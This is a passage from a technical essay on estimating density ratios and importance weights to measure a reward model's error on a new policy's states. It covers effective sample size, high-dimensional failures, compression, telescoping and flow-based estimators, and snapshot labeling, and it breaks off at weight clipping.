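*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives a formula for any two Gaussians, which reduces to this one when only the means differ.

For balanced sets, the best classifier attributes a state to the policy when w(s) > 1, which means m·s > ‖m‖²/2. For a labeled state, m·s / ‖m‖ is a standard Gaussian variable, so the classifier is right whenever that variable is below ‖m‖/2. The same holds for the policy's states by symmetry. Writing Φ for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a given value,

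accuracy = Φ(‖m‖/2) = Φ(√d / 4)

The last column of the table gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy's distribution from the labeled one, which is ‖m‖²/2, in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

| Dimensions | ESS as a share of the labels | Best classifier's accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 60% | 0.125 nats |
| 10 | 8% | 79% | 1.25 nats |
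| 40 | 0.005% | 94% | 5 nats |
| 100 | about 0.000000001% | 99.4% | 12.5 nats |

Every added coordinate reduces the expected ESS by 22%. No estimator could avoid this loss, because the calculation uses the exact weights.

The ESS calculated from a sample is never below 1, so an engineer with 1,000 labels at 40 dimensions would not see an ESS of 0.05. It would typically be around 10, with perhaps a third of the total weight on a single label. Even 10 is too optimistic, because about half of the policy's states lie farther in the direction of m than any of the 1,000 labeled states, so the sample lacks the labels that should have the largest weights. As a result, the average weight, which should be 1, would typically be a little over 0.5 at 40 dimensions and about 0.05 at 100.

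The number of dimensions alone does not cause the loss. If just one of 1,000 coordinates had a shifted mean, the exact ratio would depend only on that coordinate, and the ESS would still be 78% of the number of labels.

Differences in spread have a similar effect. Suppose the means are equal, but the policy has become more consistent, so each coordinate's standard deviation is half as large among the policy's states as among the labeled states. Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula then gives an ESS of 1.6% at 10 dimensions. If the policy's states instead have at least twice the variance of the labeled states in some direction, the average squared weight is infinite, even in one dimension.

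### Overlap and sample size in many dimensions

Real observations aren't Gaussian, but more general results exist. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies comparisons between people who received a treatment and people who didn't, which raise the same mathematical problem. It examines strict overlap, the assumption that everyone's probability of belonging to one group stays between η and 1 − η. When the two sets of states are the same size, η = 1/13 corresponds to weights between 1/12 and 12.

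Under strict overlap with this η, no classifier can be more than 92% accurate, and the KL divergence cannot exceed 2.1 nats. Neither limit depends on the number of dimensions, but every coordinate that provides new evidence about which set a state came from adds to the divergence. So as the number of coordinates grows, the average coordinate must provide almost no new evidence. The Gaussian example exceeds both limits at 40 dimensions.

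D'Amour and colleagues also bound the difference between the means. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the same η implies that the means differ by at most about 3.2/√d per coordinate on average. This bound is about 1 in 10 dimensions but only 0.03 in 10,000, the number of pixels in a small grayscale image.

Pixels are far from independent, however. A few underlying factors, such as the cup's position and the camera angle, may explain most of the variation among images. The limit on the means is then much looser, and the two sets can differ in every pixel and still overlap. Images may therefore overlap better than their pixel count suggests. Re-encoding them can improve the overlap only if the encoding discards information, because a one-to-one map leaves the density ratio unchanged, as *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) points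 out.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that exact weights need roughly exp(KL) labels, provided the logarithm of the weight stays fairly close to its average over the policy's states. For the Gaussian example, this gives about 4 labels at 10 dimensions, 150 at 40 and 270,000 at 100.

These requirements are lower than the ESS formula implies. At 40 dimensions, the formula gives about 22,000 labels for each unit of effective sample size, because it uses the average squared weight, which depends heavily on states so rare that they hardly affect most estimates. But the requirement of 150 labels at 40 dimensions is only a rough guide. The logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 3.2, which corresponds to a factor of more than 20 in either direction, so 40 dimensions is a borderline case with 1,000 labels.

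Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that a sample can be misleading about its own error, because a sample missing the largest weights can't be used to measure how much the weights vary. In one example, each observation was 100 tosses of a fair coin, weighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation of the result stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even where the actual error was large.

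### Classifiers that separate the two sets perfectly

A classifier can fail even when the true ratio is moderate, because it trains on a limited number of states. A linear classifier with d inputs can split almost any d + 1 points into any two groups. If 5,000 pooled states each have 5,000 features, the classifier can perfectly separate the labeled states from the policy's states, even when both sets come from the same distribution and every weight should be 1.

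Once the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling every logit always lowers it. The size of the odds then depends on the penalty on large coefficients or on when training stops. Suppose the sets are balanced and two held-out labeled states have logits of −2 and 1. Their weights are 0.14 and 2.7, a ratio of about 20. If training continues until every logit is five times as large, the weights become 0.00005 and 148, a ratio of more than 3 million. This scaling lowers the training loss but adds no information about the states.

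The labeled states used in training all get weights near 0. On held-out states, most weights are near 0 and a few are very large. Their sizes can change by orders of magnitude when the engineer changes the penalty or trains for longer.

### The density chasm

Collecting more data is not always a practical solution. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) uses the term "density chasm" for a gap between two distributions so wide that a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate their density ratio poorly. Rhodes et al. found that this problem typically appears when the KL divergence between the distributions exceeds about 20 nats.

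Their simplest demonstration has one dimension and one unknown parameter. It compares a target Gaussian with a standard deviation of one millionth to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The model could represent the exact ratio, and a simple search over the parameter could minimize the loss. Even with 10,000 samples from each distribution, the best-fitting parameter was far from the correct one.

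This happens because the two samples barely overlap. The chance that any of the 10,000 draws from the wide Gaussian lands within five millionths of zero is about 4%. Without such draws, very different ratio estimates separate the samples almost equally well. Over the range that Rhodes and colleagues tested, increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly. The divergence in this example is about 13 nats, so a divergence below 20 nats does not guarantee a reliable estimate.

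Another experiment used Gaussians with up to 320 dimensions. The target distribution had pairs of coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, while the other distribution had independent coordinates. Each pair adds about 0.5 nats to the divergence, which reaches 20 nats at around 80 dimensions. Beyond that point, the ordinary classifier's estimates became severely inaccurate.

In a test on images of handwritten digits, the classifier estimated the density ratio between the digits and Gaussian noise. Multiplying the noise density by this ratio should have given a good model of the digits, but the product scored between 1.96 and 2.01 bits per pixel (lower is better), little or no better than the 2.01 of the noise alone. A proposed remedy, estimating the ratio in several smaller steps, brought the score below 1.4. When a neural network that already modeled the digits well replaced the noise, the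 ordinary classifier did about as well as the stepwise method. How much the two distributions differed therefore mattered more than the number of pixels.

Even an exact ratio usually becomes useless for reweighting labels before the divergence reaches 20 nats. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, a divergence of 20 nats requires about 500 million labels. In the Gaussian example, it corresponds to 160 dimensions, but 1,000 labels were already barely enough at 40. If the two sets of states are truly 20 nats apart, the problem is with the labels, and even a perfect estimator wouldn't solve it.

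### Concentration of kernel distances

KMM uses a kernel to identify which labeled states are near the policy's states, but in many dimensions, nearly all states are about equally far apart. For two independent states from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, the squared distance has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). The standard deviation is therefore √(2/d) times the mean, or 45% of it at 10 dimensions and 1.4% at 10,000.

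A common shortcut is to set the kernel width to the median distance between states. At 10,000 dimensions, almost every pair of states then has a similarity between 0.60 and 0.62. If only one coordinate matters, such as the height of the cup, changing it by one standard deviation typically changes a similarity by a few thousandths of a percent. Chance differences in the other 9,999 coordinates change it by over a hundred times as much. KMM's weights stay close to 1, as they do with a very narrow kernel, and most of their remaining variation is due to chance.

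A narrow kernel can also concentrate the weight on a few points. Suppose 4 of the 1,000 labeled images are near-copies of policy images, perhaps because the robot paused in the same place. Each of the four matches 40 of the 4,000 policy images with a similarity of 0.9, and all other similarities are close to 0. For these four images, κ = (1,000 / 4,000) × 40 × 0.9 = 9. If the average weight must be exactly 1, they get weights of about 10 and the rest get 0.96. With the loose tolerance that Huang and colleagues used, however, the four get weights of 9 and the rest get 0. The ESS is then 4, and only the labels from where the robot paused count.

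There is little experimental evidence on KMM in many dimensions. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Importance Weighting Techniques in Mitigating Sample Selection Bias* (Tociu, 2023), a bachelor's thesis, tested KMM and KLIEP on artificial classification tasks with 10 to 50 features. It scored each method by the share of the accuracy lost to biased sampling that weighting recovered. Between 10 and 50 features, KMM's score fell by 41, 27 and 24 percentage points under three kinds of bias, even though the training set grew with the number of features.

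KLIEP's score hardly changed, but it recovered less than 8% of the lost accuracy at every size, so its score had little room to fall. The small change is therefore weak evidence for Tociu's suggestion that dimension doesn't necessarily harm every method.

### KLIEP and uLSIF: basis functions that cover almost nothing

KLIEP and uLSIF build the ratio from about 100 Gaussian kernels, which cover very little of a high-dimensional space. If the states follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and the kernels have a width of 1, a state at a typical distance from a kernel's center has a similarity to it of exp(−d). This is 0.14 in 2 dimensions, 0.00005 in 10 and effectively 0 in 40.

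On high-dimensional observations, KLIEP's cross-validation tends to choose wide kernels, which make the estimated ratio almost flat, so the weights move toward 1, their fixed average. uLSIF doesn't fix the average, so its weights shrink toward 0 if the kernels are too narrow.

Both patterns appear in a comparison by Xu, Wei and Ma (2025) in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*. They drew 1,000 points from each of two distributions that differed in a two-dimensional plane, placed the plane in a space with up to 100 dimensions, and added noise to every coordinate. To avoid infinite values, they measured errors in the ratio of one density to the average of the two, which lies between 0 and 2. The table gives the mean squared error over 100 repetitions.

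| Dimensions | Noise | Neural network | uLSIF | KLIEP | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 1.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

KLIEP was the most accurate method in 2 dimensions, but its error was six times as large in 100. Xu and colleagues observed that its ratios clustered more closely around 1 as the dimension grew. At 100 dimensions, uLSIF's error was 0.99 higher than KLIEP's. On this measure, predicting 0 everywhere gives an error exactly 1 higher than predicting 1 everywhere, which suggests that uLSIF was returning ratios near 0 for almost every point.

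The kernel widths probably explain uLSIF's collapse. Xu and colleagues selected its width from 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Even at a width of 1, the added noise multiplies a typical similarity by 0.67 in the first 40-dimensional test, by 0.03 in the second and by 0.0001 at 100 dimensions. Wider kernels might have reduced the error considerably, so the table is stronger evidence of the danger of keeping the same settings as the dimension grows than of a limit of the method.

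Logistic regression already had a high error in 2 dimensions, so dimension explains only part of its poor results. In the higher-dimensional tests, it gave extreme probabilities to a few outlying points. The neural network, which Xu and colleagues trained with a loss they chose, had the lowest error in every test above 2 dimensions. With noise, however, it pushed its estimates for points that were equally common in both distributions toward one extreme or the other.

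### A moderate ratio in 20 dimensions

A stronger classifier can do much better than the kernel methods. *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios* (Awaya, Xu and Ma, 2025) compared estimators on 20-dimensional data in which the two distributions differed along a few hidden directions. The tree-based methods add up many small decision trees. The table gives the mean squared error of the log ratio with 5,000 points from each distribution.

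| Method | All points shifted | Most points shifted | Narrower spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with a density-ratio loss | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.128 |
| Boosted-tree classifier | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| The same classifier after calibration | 0.488 | 0.160 | 0.534 |
| KLIEP | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.547 |
| uLSIF | 0.602 | 3.422 | 0.546 |

In the first test, exact weights would have an ESS of about 37% of the labels, so the ratio was well worth estimating. The classifier's typical error was a factor of about 1.3, compared with 2.1 for KLIEP. Predicting a ratio of 1 everywhere would have given an error of about 1.2 in the log ratio, so KLIEP did find some of the difference. In the middle test, uLSIF's typical error was a factor of more than 6. In the last test, KLIEP and uLSIF had almost identical errors that barely varied between datasets, which is consistent with both returning nearly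 constant ratios.

Calibrating the classifier made it considerably worse. The calibrated version estimated the density of the classifier's scores in each group and divided one density by the other, which is unreliable where either group has few scores.

Awaya and colleagues ran both kernel methods with a software package's default settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. They repeated the tests with 9,000 points from one distribution and 1,000 from the other, which is closer to having many policy states and few labels. The classifier's error roughly doubled but stayed well below KLIEP's, which hardly changed. They warn that tree methods generally work poorly beyond a few hundred dimensions, and that poor overlap can make their own estimates unstable. Raw camera images usually have both problems.

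### When the weights follow the lighting

Labeled states and policy states often come from different recording sessions. The lighting may have changed, someone may have moved the camera, or the new policy may hold the arm in a different pose between attempts. A classifier can use any of these differences to tell the sets apart, even if the expert's label doesn't depend on them. Length can have the same effect with text. If the policy's responses are much longer than the labeled ones, the longest labeled responses get the largest weights, whatever their quality.

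Suppose a lamp was on in every image from the cup policy, but in only 20 of the 1,000 labeled images. Those 20 are spread over the regions like the rest of the labels, with 14 in region A, 5 in B and 1 in C. A classifier that uses only the lamp gives each of the 20 images a weight of 50 and the other 980 a weight of 0. The weights average 1, as they should, but the weighted estimate of the reward model's error is 8%, the same as without weights. The true error is 27.5%.

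A perfect classifier would not solve the problem. It would account for both the lamp and the region, so the single labeled image in region C with the lamp on would get a weight of 12 × 50 = 600, and the ESS would fall from 132 to 2.6. These weights are the exact density ratios for complete images, so the low ESS comes from an extreme ratio rather than a bad estimate. The ratio is extreme because the images contain information the correction doesn't need.

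Researchers have studied this problem in adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier called a discriminator learns to tell an agent's behavior from an expert's. The agent earns reward for behavior that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that discriminators tend to learn spurious associations between visual features and the expert's data. The reward then gives the agent little information about the task, and the agent performs poorly. Constraining the discriminator gave clearly better results than standard adversarial imitation on robot manipulation tasks with camera input.

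In *SeMAIL* (2023), the agent and the expert performed the same task, controlling a simulated cheetah, but with different videos playing in the background. An earlier method, V-MAIL, kept all the information in the images, and its discriminator gave the agent's behavior a probability near 0 of being the expert's. SeMAIL kept only the task-relevant information, mainly the cheetah's body, and the probability was close to 0.5.

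For balanced sets, V-MAIL's probabilities would give extreme weights and SeMAIL's would give weights close to 1, so the background alone could make the weights useless. However, the backgrounds in this experiment never overlapped, which is a harsher test than a change of lighting. SeMAIL's figure of 0.5 may also be partly due to the agent imitating the expert well, since an agent that receives a useful reward becomes harder to distinguish from the expert.

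When an estimator relies on irrelevant features, the labeled images with the largest weights share a lamp, a camera angle or a recording date, while the average weight differs little between regions A, B and C. An engineer who sees only the distribution of the weights could easily mistake the large weights for evidence of a real change in the policy's behavior.

Removing the lighting from the classifier's input is safe only if the reward model's errors don't depend on the lighting either. Even if the expert ignores the lamp, a reward model that takes the whole image as input might score cups in the lamp's glare incorrectly. Weights based only on the cup's position would not account for those errors.

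## Getting usable ratios from high-dimensional observations

In the lamp example, exact weights for complete images had an ESS of 2.6, but weights that depended only on the cup's region would have had an ESS of 132. Compressing the state before estimating the ratio can therefore make the exact weights less extreme. Researchers have also developed estimators that bridge a wide gap between two distributions in small steps, which can correct a bad estimate but don't change the exact weights.

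### Estimating the ratio on a compressed state

A compression φ(s) keeps some features of a state and discards the rest, so many states can share the same value. The compressed ratio compares how often each value z occurs in the two distributions:

w_φ(z) = Pr_dπ[φ(s) = z] / Pr_pL[φ(s) = z]

Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction*, prove that the variance of this ratio is never larger than the variance of the original one. They prove it for state-action ratios, by induction on the number of states that φ merges. A shorter argument uses the fact that w_φ(z) is the average of w(s) over the labeled states with φ(s) = z. By the law of total variance,

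Var(w) = Var(w_φ) + E[Var(w | φ)]

The last term is the variance of the weights among merged states. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if merged states already had equal weights. As the number of labels grows, the ESS divided by that number approaches 1 / (1 + Var(w)), so compression raises this fraction or leaves it unchanged. In the 40-dimensional Gaussian example, keeping only 5 coordinates would raise the ESS from 0.005% to 29% of the labels.

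Pavse and Hanna illustrate the theorem with a task in which two paths pass through equivalent states. The old policy nearly always takes one path and the new policy nearly always takes the other, so the ratios are near 0 and near 100. Merging the two states gives a ratio of 1. If each policy takes its preferred path 99% of the time, merging them raises the ESS from about 1% of the labels to 100%.

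Another experiment tested compression on four simulated robots. It used a DICE method, with and without compression, to estimate a policy's average reward from data that other policies had collected.

| Task | Numbers in the full state | Numbers kept | What φ keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 11 | 4 | Vector from arm to goal, angular velocities |
| Walker | 18 | 3 | Body position and angle |
| Pusher | 23 | 6 | Vectors from object to arm and from object to goal |
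| Ant maze | 29 | 2 | Position in the maze |

In the ant maze, a four-legged robot receives a reward only near a fixed goal. Two policies rarely put its legs in the same configuration, but they may well follow similar routes. Compression gave a lower error for a given number of recorded trajectories. Pavse and Hanna tuned each method by comparing its estimates with the true answer, which an engineer couldn't do in practice. But on the ant maze with only five trajectories, the compressed version was also less sensitive to its learning rates.

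DICE requires more of φ than the variance theorem does. States that φ merges must lead to each next value of φ with the same probability, and the new policy must choose actions the same way in all of them. The four robot tasks didn't meet these conditions, so the good results there weren't guaranteed. An engineer with states from both distributions can avoid these conditions by training a classifier on φ(s), because it compares the two samples directly and doesn't use transitions.

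### When compressed weights give the right loss

Pavse and Hanna require merged states to have the same reward. They could check this because the reward in each task was a known formula. For a reward model, the requirement is harder to meet, because the weights multiply the model's loss, and the loss depends on both the expert's label and the model's prediction. If both depend on the state only through φ(s), the compressed weights give the right average loss. Otherwise, the error is

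E_pL[w · ℓ] − E_pL[w_φ · ℓ] = E_pL[Cov(w, ℓ | φ)]

The right side is the average covariance between the original weight and the loss among merged states. Discarding a feature is therefore harmless if it affects only the weights or only the loss.

Suppose glare from the lamp raises the reward model's error in region C from 40% to 60%. The lamp is on in all of the policy's images, so the true error on those images is 39.5%. Only one of the 50 labeled images in region C has the lamp on, so weights based only on the region give an estimate of 27.7%.

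One solution is to give the reward model only φ(s) as input. Its predictions then can't depend on the lamp, and the remaining requirement is that states with the same φ(s) receive the same labels in both sets. But the reward model can't use anything φ discards, even if it would help.

### Choosing the features

The features that determine the reward are hard to list in advance because the reward model is supposed to learn them. An engineer who could list them all might not need an expert to label states by eye. The options differ in which requirement they are likely to meet.

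| Choice of φ | Does the label depend only on φ? | Does the prediction depend only on φ? | Exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen features | If the list is complete | Only if the reward model uses the same features | Usually much less extreme |
| Pretrained embedding | Probably, if it keeps enough detail | If the reward model uses the embedding as its input | Often still extreme |
| The reward model's last layer | Not where the model overlooks something | Yes | Usually less extreme |

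Hand-chosen features, such as the cup's distance from the edge and whether the gripper is closed, are often the best starting point. There are few of them, so KLIEP and kernel mean matching become practical again, and an engineer can discuss with the expert whether any are missing. But the features have to be measured. If software estimates the cup's position from images and makes larger errors when the lamp is on, the lighting can affect the weights again.

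A pretrained embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or more, that a network trained on other images computes from a new image. Because the network wasn't built for this task, the numbers may well encode the lighting and the camera angle. A classifier could then separate the two sets almost as easily as before. Keeping only the few directions in which the embeddings vary most doesn't necessarily help, since lighting may account for much of that variation.

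The reward model's last-layer features are useful for estimating the ratio because the model's prediction depends only on them. But they are least reliable where the reward model is wrong. For example, if the features of Guan and colleagues' judge were nearly the same for a low hover and a finished placement, a ratio estimated on them would treat the two as one kind of state. Labels on finished placements would then stand in for labels on hovers, and the weighted error would look low. The features also change each time the engineer retrains the reward model, so the weights have to be estimated again.

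Engineers can sometimes test whether a discarded feature matters by comparing the reward model's errors on labeled states with and without that feature, within the same region. The lamp example has only one labeled image in region C with the lamp on, which is far too few for this test.

### Learned projections

A program can also learn which features to use, but the usual objective finds the features that best distinguish the two sets, which aren't necessarily the ones that determine the reward. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation*, approximate the ratio by a product:

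w(s) ≈ f₁(a₁·s) · f₂(a₂·s) · f₃(a₃·s) · …

Each a is a direction in state space, and each f is a function of a single number, the state's position along that direction. The method adds one factor at a time. It searches for the direction and function that most reduce the least-squares error of the ratio, multiplies the current estimate by the new factor, and stops when the loss on held-out data no longer improves.

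One-dimensional functions are much easier to fit than high-dimensional ones. Wang and colleagues point out that with b basis functions, the approximation error of a method like KLIEP is proportional to b^(−s/d), where d is the number of dimensions and s measures the ratio's smoothness. With 100 kernels and s = 2, this factor is 0.01 in 2 dimensions but 0.79 in 40.

One test compared methods for estimating an average log ratio in 40 dimensions from 5,000 points. The true value was 10.2 nats. KLIEP was off by 10.0 nats, so it detected almost none of the difference between the two distributions. A classifier was off by 7.2 and the learned projections by 3.0. Even an error of 3 nats means a typical weight is off by a factor of about 20.

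Wang and colleagues then used the weights to train regression models under covariate shift. The table gives the mean squared error on the target data, divided by the variance of the outcome and averaged over 15 repetitions.

| Dataset | No weights | KLIEP | Classifier | Learned projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.544 | 0.531 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Billboard Spotify | 0.582 | 0.565 | 0.579 | 0.559 |
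| Cancer mortality | 0.704 | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.661 |
| Computer activity | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.199 |
| Diamond prices | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.183 | 0.133 |

The gains are large on the last two datasets, but the test suited the method. Wang and colleagues created the shift by selecting training examples according to one random projection of the inputs, so a single factor could represent the exact ratio. A single factor may not be enough when the shift comes from a change in a robot's behavior.

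Learned projections approximate the ratio for the full state, so they don't require the reward to be a function of φ, but they also can't make the exact weights less extreme. In the lamp example, the first direction learned would probably correspond to the lamp.

### Telescoping estimation

Rhodes and colleagues designed telescoping estimation to cross the density chasm. Their method places intermediate distributions, called waymarks, between the two sets and writes the ratio as a product of K smaller ones:

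d_π / p_L = (p_1 / p_0) · (p_2 / p_1) · … · (p_K / p_{K−1})

Here p_0 is the labeled distribution and p_K is the policy's. Every density in between appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The procedure is:

1. Pair each labeled state x_0 at random with one of the policy's states, x_K.
2. Blend each pair into a series of waymark states, x_k = √(1 − α_k²) · x_0 + α_k · x_K, where α_k rises from 0 to 1. The square root keeps the variance constant if both sets have the same variance.
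3. Train a classifier to tell each waymark set from the next. Rhodes and colleagues use one network for all the classifiers, with a separate output layer for each, and minimize the average of their logistic losses.
4. Convert each classifier's odds to a ratio, evaluate all K ratios at the same labeled state, and multiply them.

For text and other discrete data, which can't be meaningfully blended, a waymark can take some coordinates from one state and the rest from the other. The engineer has to choose the number and spacing of waymarks by trial and error.

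Each classifier trains on its own two waymark sets, but step 4 applies every classifier to the original labeled states. A classifier trained near the policy's end of the chain may have had no similar states in its training data. Rhodes and colleagues didn't find this to be a problem in their experiments, possibly because the classifiers shared a network, but recommend studying it further. Errors also add up across the chain, so if each of four log ratios is too high by 0.1, the final weight is almost 50% too high.

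In their one-dimensional example, telescoping recovered the ratio almost exactly from the same samples that had misled an ordinary classifier.

### From discrete steps to time scores

With ever more waymarks, the product of ratios becomes an integral:

log w(s) = ∫₀¹ ∂_t log p_t(s) dt

The distribution p_t moves from the labeled distribution at t = 0 to the policy's at t = 1. The quantity inside the integral, called the time score, is the rate at which the log density at state s changes with t. For the Gaussian example with mean difference m, p_t can be a Gaussian with mean tm and variance 1 in each coordinate. The time score is then m·s − t‖m‖², and integrating it from t = 0 to t = 1 gives m·s − ‖m‖²/2, the exact log ratio from before.

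For real data, p_t is unknown, so a neural network has to learn the time score. An early method used a loss that required differentiating the network twice, which was slow. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simpler target. Once the endpoints of a blend are fixed and a little noise is added, the blended state follows a Gaussian distribution whose time score has a formula. A network trained to predict this value for many random endpoints learns the average, which is the time score of p_t. On images of handwritten digits, a training step took 58 milliseconds, compared with 347 for the early method, and the model scored 1.26 bits per pixel, compared with 1.30 (lower is better).

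Yu and colleagues warn against relying too much on such scores, because an estimated ratio may not correspond to a density that integrates to 1. *ENFR* (2026) makes the same point about imperfectly trained time-score models. For a reward model, the weights may therefore not average 1 and could all be too large or too small.

In theory, every path from one distribution to the other gives the same integral, but in practice the path affects the accuracy. In *A Minimum Variance Path Principle*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to the variance of the time score along the path, which appears in their error bound. They train the path to reduce this variance. In the Gaussian example, the average variance is 10 if the mean moves at a constant speed and 13.3 if the mean follows t²m, which starts slowly and speeds up.

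Integrating the time score can take hundreds of network evaluations for each state. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces the integral with a weighted sum whose weights are computed once and reused for every state. *Any-Step Density Ratio Estimation via Interval-Annealed Secant Alignment* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to output the average time score over an interval directly. In 160 dimensions, where the true average log ratio was 40 nats, its mean squared error with two evaluations was 0.72, compared with 1,216 and 500 for two earlier time-score methods. On an easier problem, in 40 dimensions with ten evaluations, its error was 0.20, compared with 0.27 and 0.02 for the earlier methods.

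### Flow-based estimates

Flow models turn random noise into realistic data by moving each point gradually along a learned path. They can also run backward to compute how likely a given data point is. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (Antipov, Palma et al., 2026) uses one flow model for both distributions, with an input that specifies which of the two to generate. Both distributions start from the same noise, so their log ratio there is 0. The paper's method, scRatio, follows a data point back to noise and adds up the changes in the log ratio along that single path. Computing the two densities separately would take longer and combine the errors of two calculations.

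The table shows the absolute error in an average log ratio between correlated and independent Gaussians, in nats, with 100,000 samples from each distribution.

| Dimensions | True value | Classifier | Time score | Conditional time score | scRatio with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.1 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 10.2 | 9.99 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 80 | 20.4 | 19.51 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
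| 160 | 40.9 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 320 | 81.7 | 26.68 | 3.55 | 2.15 | 1.16 |

The classifier missed nearly the whole difference at 40 and 80 dimensions, but its error at 160 was small, which is hard to explain. scRatio was sensitive to its settings at 320 dimensions, where versions without the added noise were off by about 21 nats.

These tests measure an average log ratio, so errors on individual states can cancel out. They also use far more data than most engineers have labeled, but estimating the ratio doesn't require labels. If the expert labeled a random sample of a large log, the engineer can use the whole log to represent the labeled distribution.

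### Why a better estimate does not add overlap

In the 40-dimensional Gaussian example, the policy's mean is 0.5 in every coordinate and the labeled mean is 0. Blending with α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gives three waymarks with means of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375, so each step moves every coordinate by 0.125. The squared length of a step is 40 × 0.125² = 0.625, and the ESS for one step is exp(−0.625), or about 54%.

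| | Each of the four steps | The product of all four |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.31 nats | 5 nats |
| Best classifier's accuracy | 65% | 94% |
| ESS as a share of the samples | 54% | 0.005% |

Each of the four ratios is easy to learn, but their product is the original ratio, and its ESS is still 0.005% of the labels. The steps all point in the same direction, so a state with a large weight in one step has a large weight in every step. Multiplying the four ESS shares gives about 8%, which would be correct only if the steps were independent. More waymarks would make each step easier but leave the product unchanged.

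Even a very accurate estimate can therefore be useless for weighting. Antipov and colleagues also tested scRatio on pairs of Gaussians in up to 30 dimensions, with means that differed by 1 in every coordinate, and it estimated the log ratio more accurately than the alternatives. In 30 dimensions, even the exact weights would reduce the ESS to exp(−30) of the number of labels, or about one ten-trillionth. This wasn't a problem for biologists comparing cells, who want the log ratio itself, but an engineer training a reward model needs labels for states the policy visits.

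Bridging is worthwhile when the exact ratio is moderate but a classifier estimates it badly. It can also show that the ratio is too extreme to use, because the average of log w over the policy's states is the KL divergence.

### Labeling states from intermediate policies

Waymarks can't supply the missing labels. A blend of an image from region A with one from region C shows two translucent cups, and an expert can't say whether it is a success. But a policy that improves gradually passes through real intermediate stages. If an engineer saves snapshots (copies of the policy) during training, an expert can label the states those snapshots visit.

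Suppose 800 of the 1,000 cup labels come from the original source and 200 from a snapshot that spends 40% of its time in region A, 30% in B and 30% in C. Region C then has 100 labels instead of 50, its weight falls from 12 to 6, and the ESS rises from 132 to 252.

The improvement is much larger when the original overlap is poor. In the Gaussian example, suppose the state distributions of three snapshots happen to match the three waymarks, and the expert labels 250 states from each snapshot and 250 from the original source. Numerical integration gives an ESS of about 17%, or 173 of the 1,000 labels. The total number of labels is unchanged, and the policy's own states still have no labels.

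This benefit requires pooling all the labeled states and estimating a single ratio between the policy's states and the pool. The pooled density is never much smaller than the latest snapshot's contribution to it, so a state that was rare in the original set no longer needs an enormous weight. Estimating a separate ratio for each batch would bring back the enormous weights in the original batch.

For the current policy alone, labeling its own states works even better. In the Gaussian example, collecting all 750 new labels on those states would give an ESS of at least 75%. Snapshots are useful because the reward model guides every stage of training, so labels have to be collected over time. Each batch of labels keeps the weights moderate for the next stage, whereas a single batch at the end comes too late to prevent earlier mistakes. The experts have to apply the same standard in every session,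 or the pooled labels will violate the covariate shift assumption.

Snapshots can also reveal failures nobody thought to include. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, labeling a sample of the untrained policy's attempts would probably have exposed the judge's weakness on low hovers before training began.

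## Clipping, self-normalizing and flattening the weights

When nobody can label more states and the weights are still too uneven to use, an engineer can even out the weights, for example by capping the largest ones. Such changes usually reduce variance but add some bias, and the cup example is simple enough that we can calculate both.

### The plain weighted estimate

Suppose an engineer wants to know R, the reward model's average loss on the states the policy visits. The expert has labeled n independently drawn states, with weights w_i and losses ℓ_i. The plain weighted estimate is

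R̂ = (1/n) Σ w_i ℓ_i

By the importance-weighting identity, this has no bias if the weights are exact. Its variance is

Var = (E[w²ℓ²] − R²) / n

where the expectation is over the labeled distribution. For the cup, the loss is 1 when the reward model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Region C adds 0.05 × 144 × 40% = 2.88 to E[w²ℓ²], while A and B together add only 0.037. The variance is therefore about 2.84 / n. The standard error is 16.9 percentage points with 100 labels and 5.3 with 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from region C.

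### Clipping

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap τ by τ. The bias is the loss removed above the cap:

Bias = −E[max(w − τ, 0) · ℓ]

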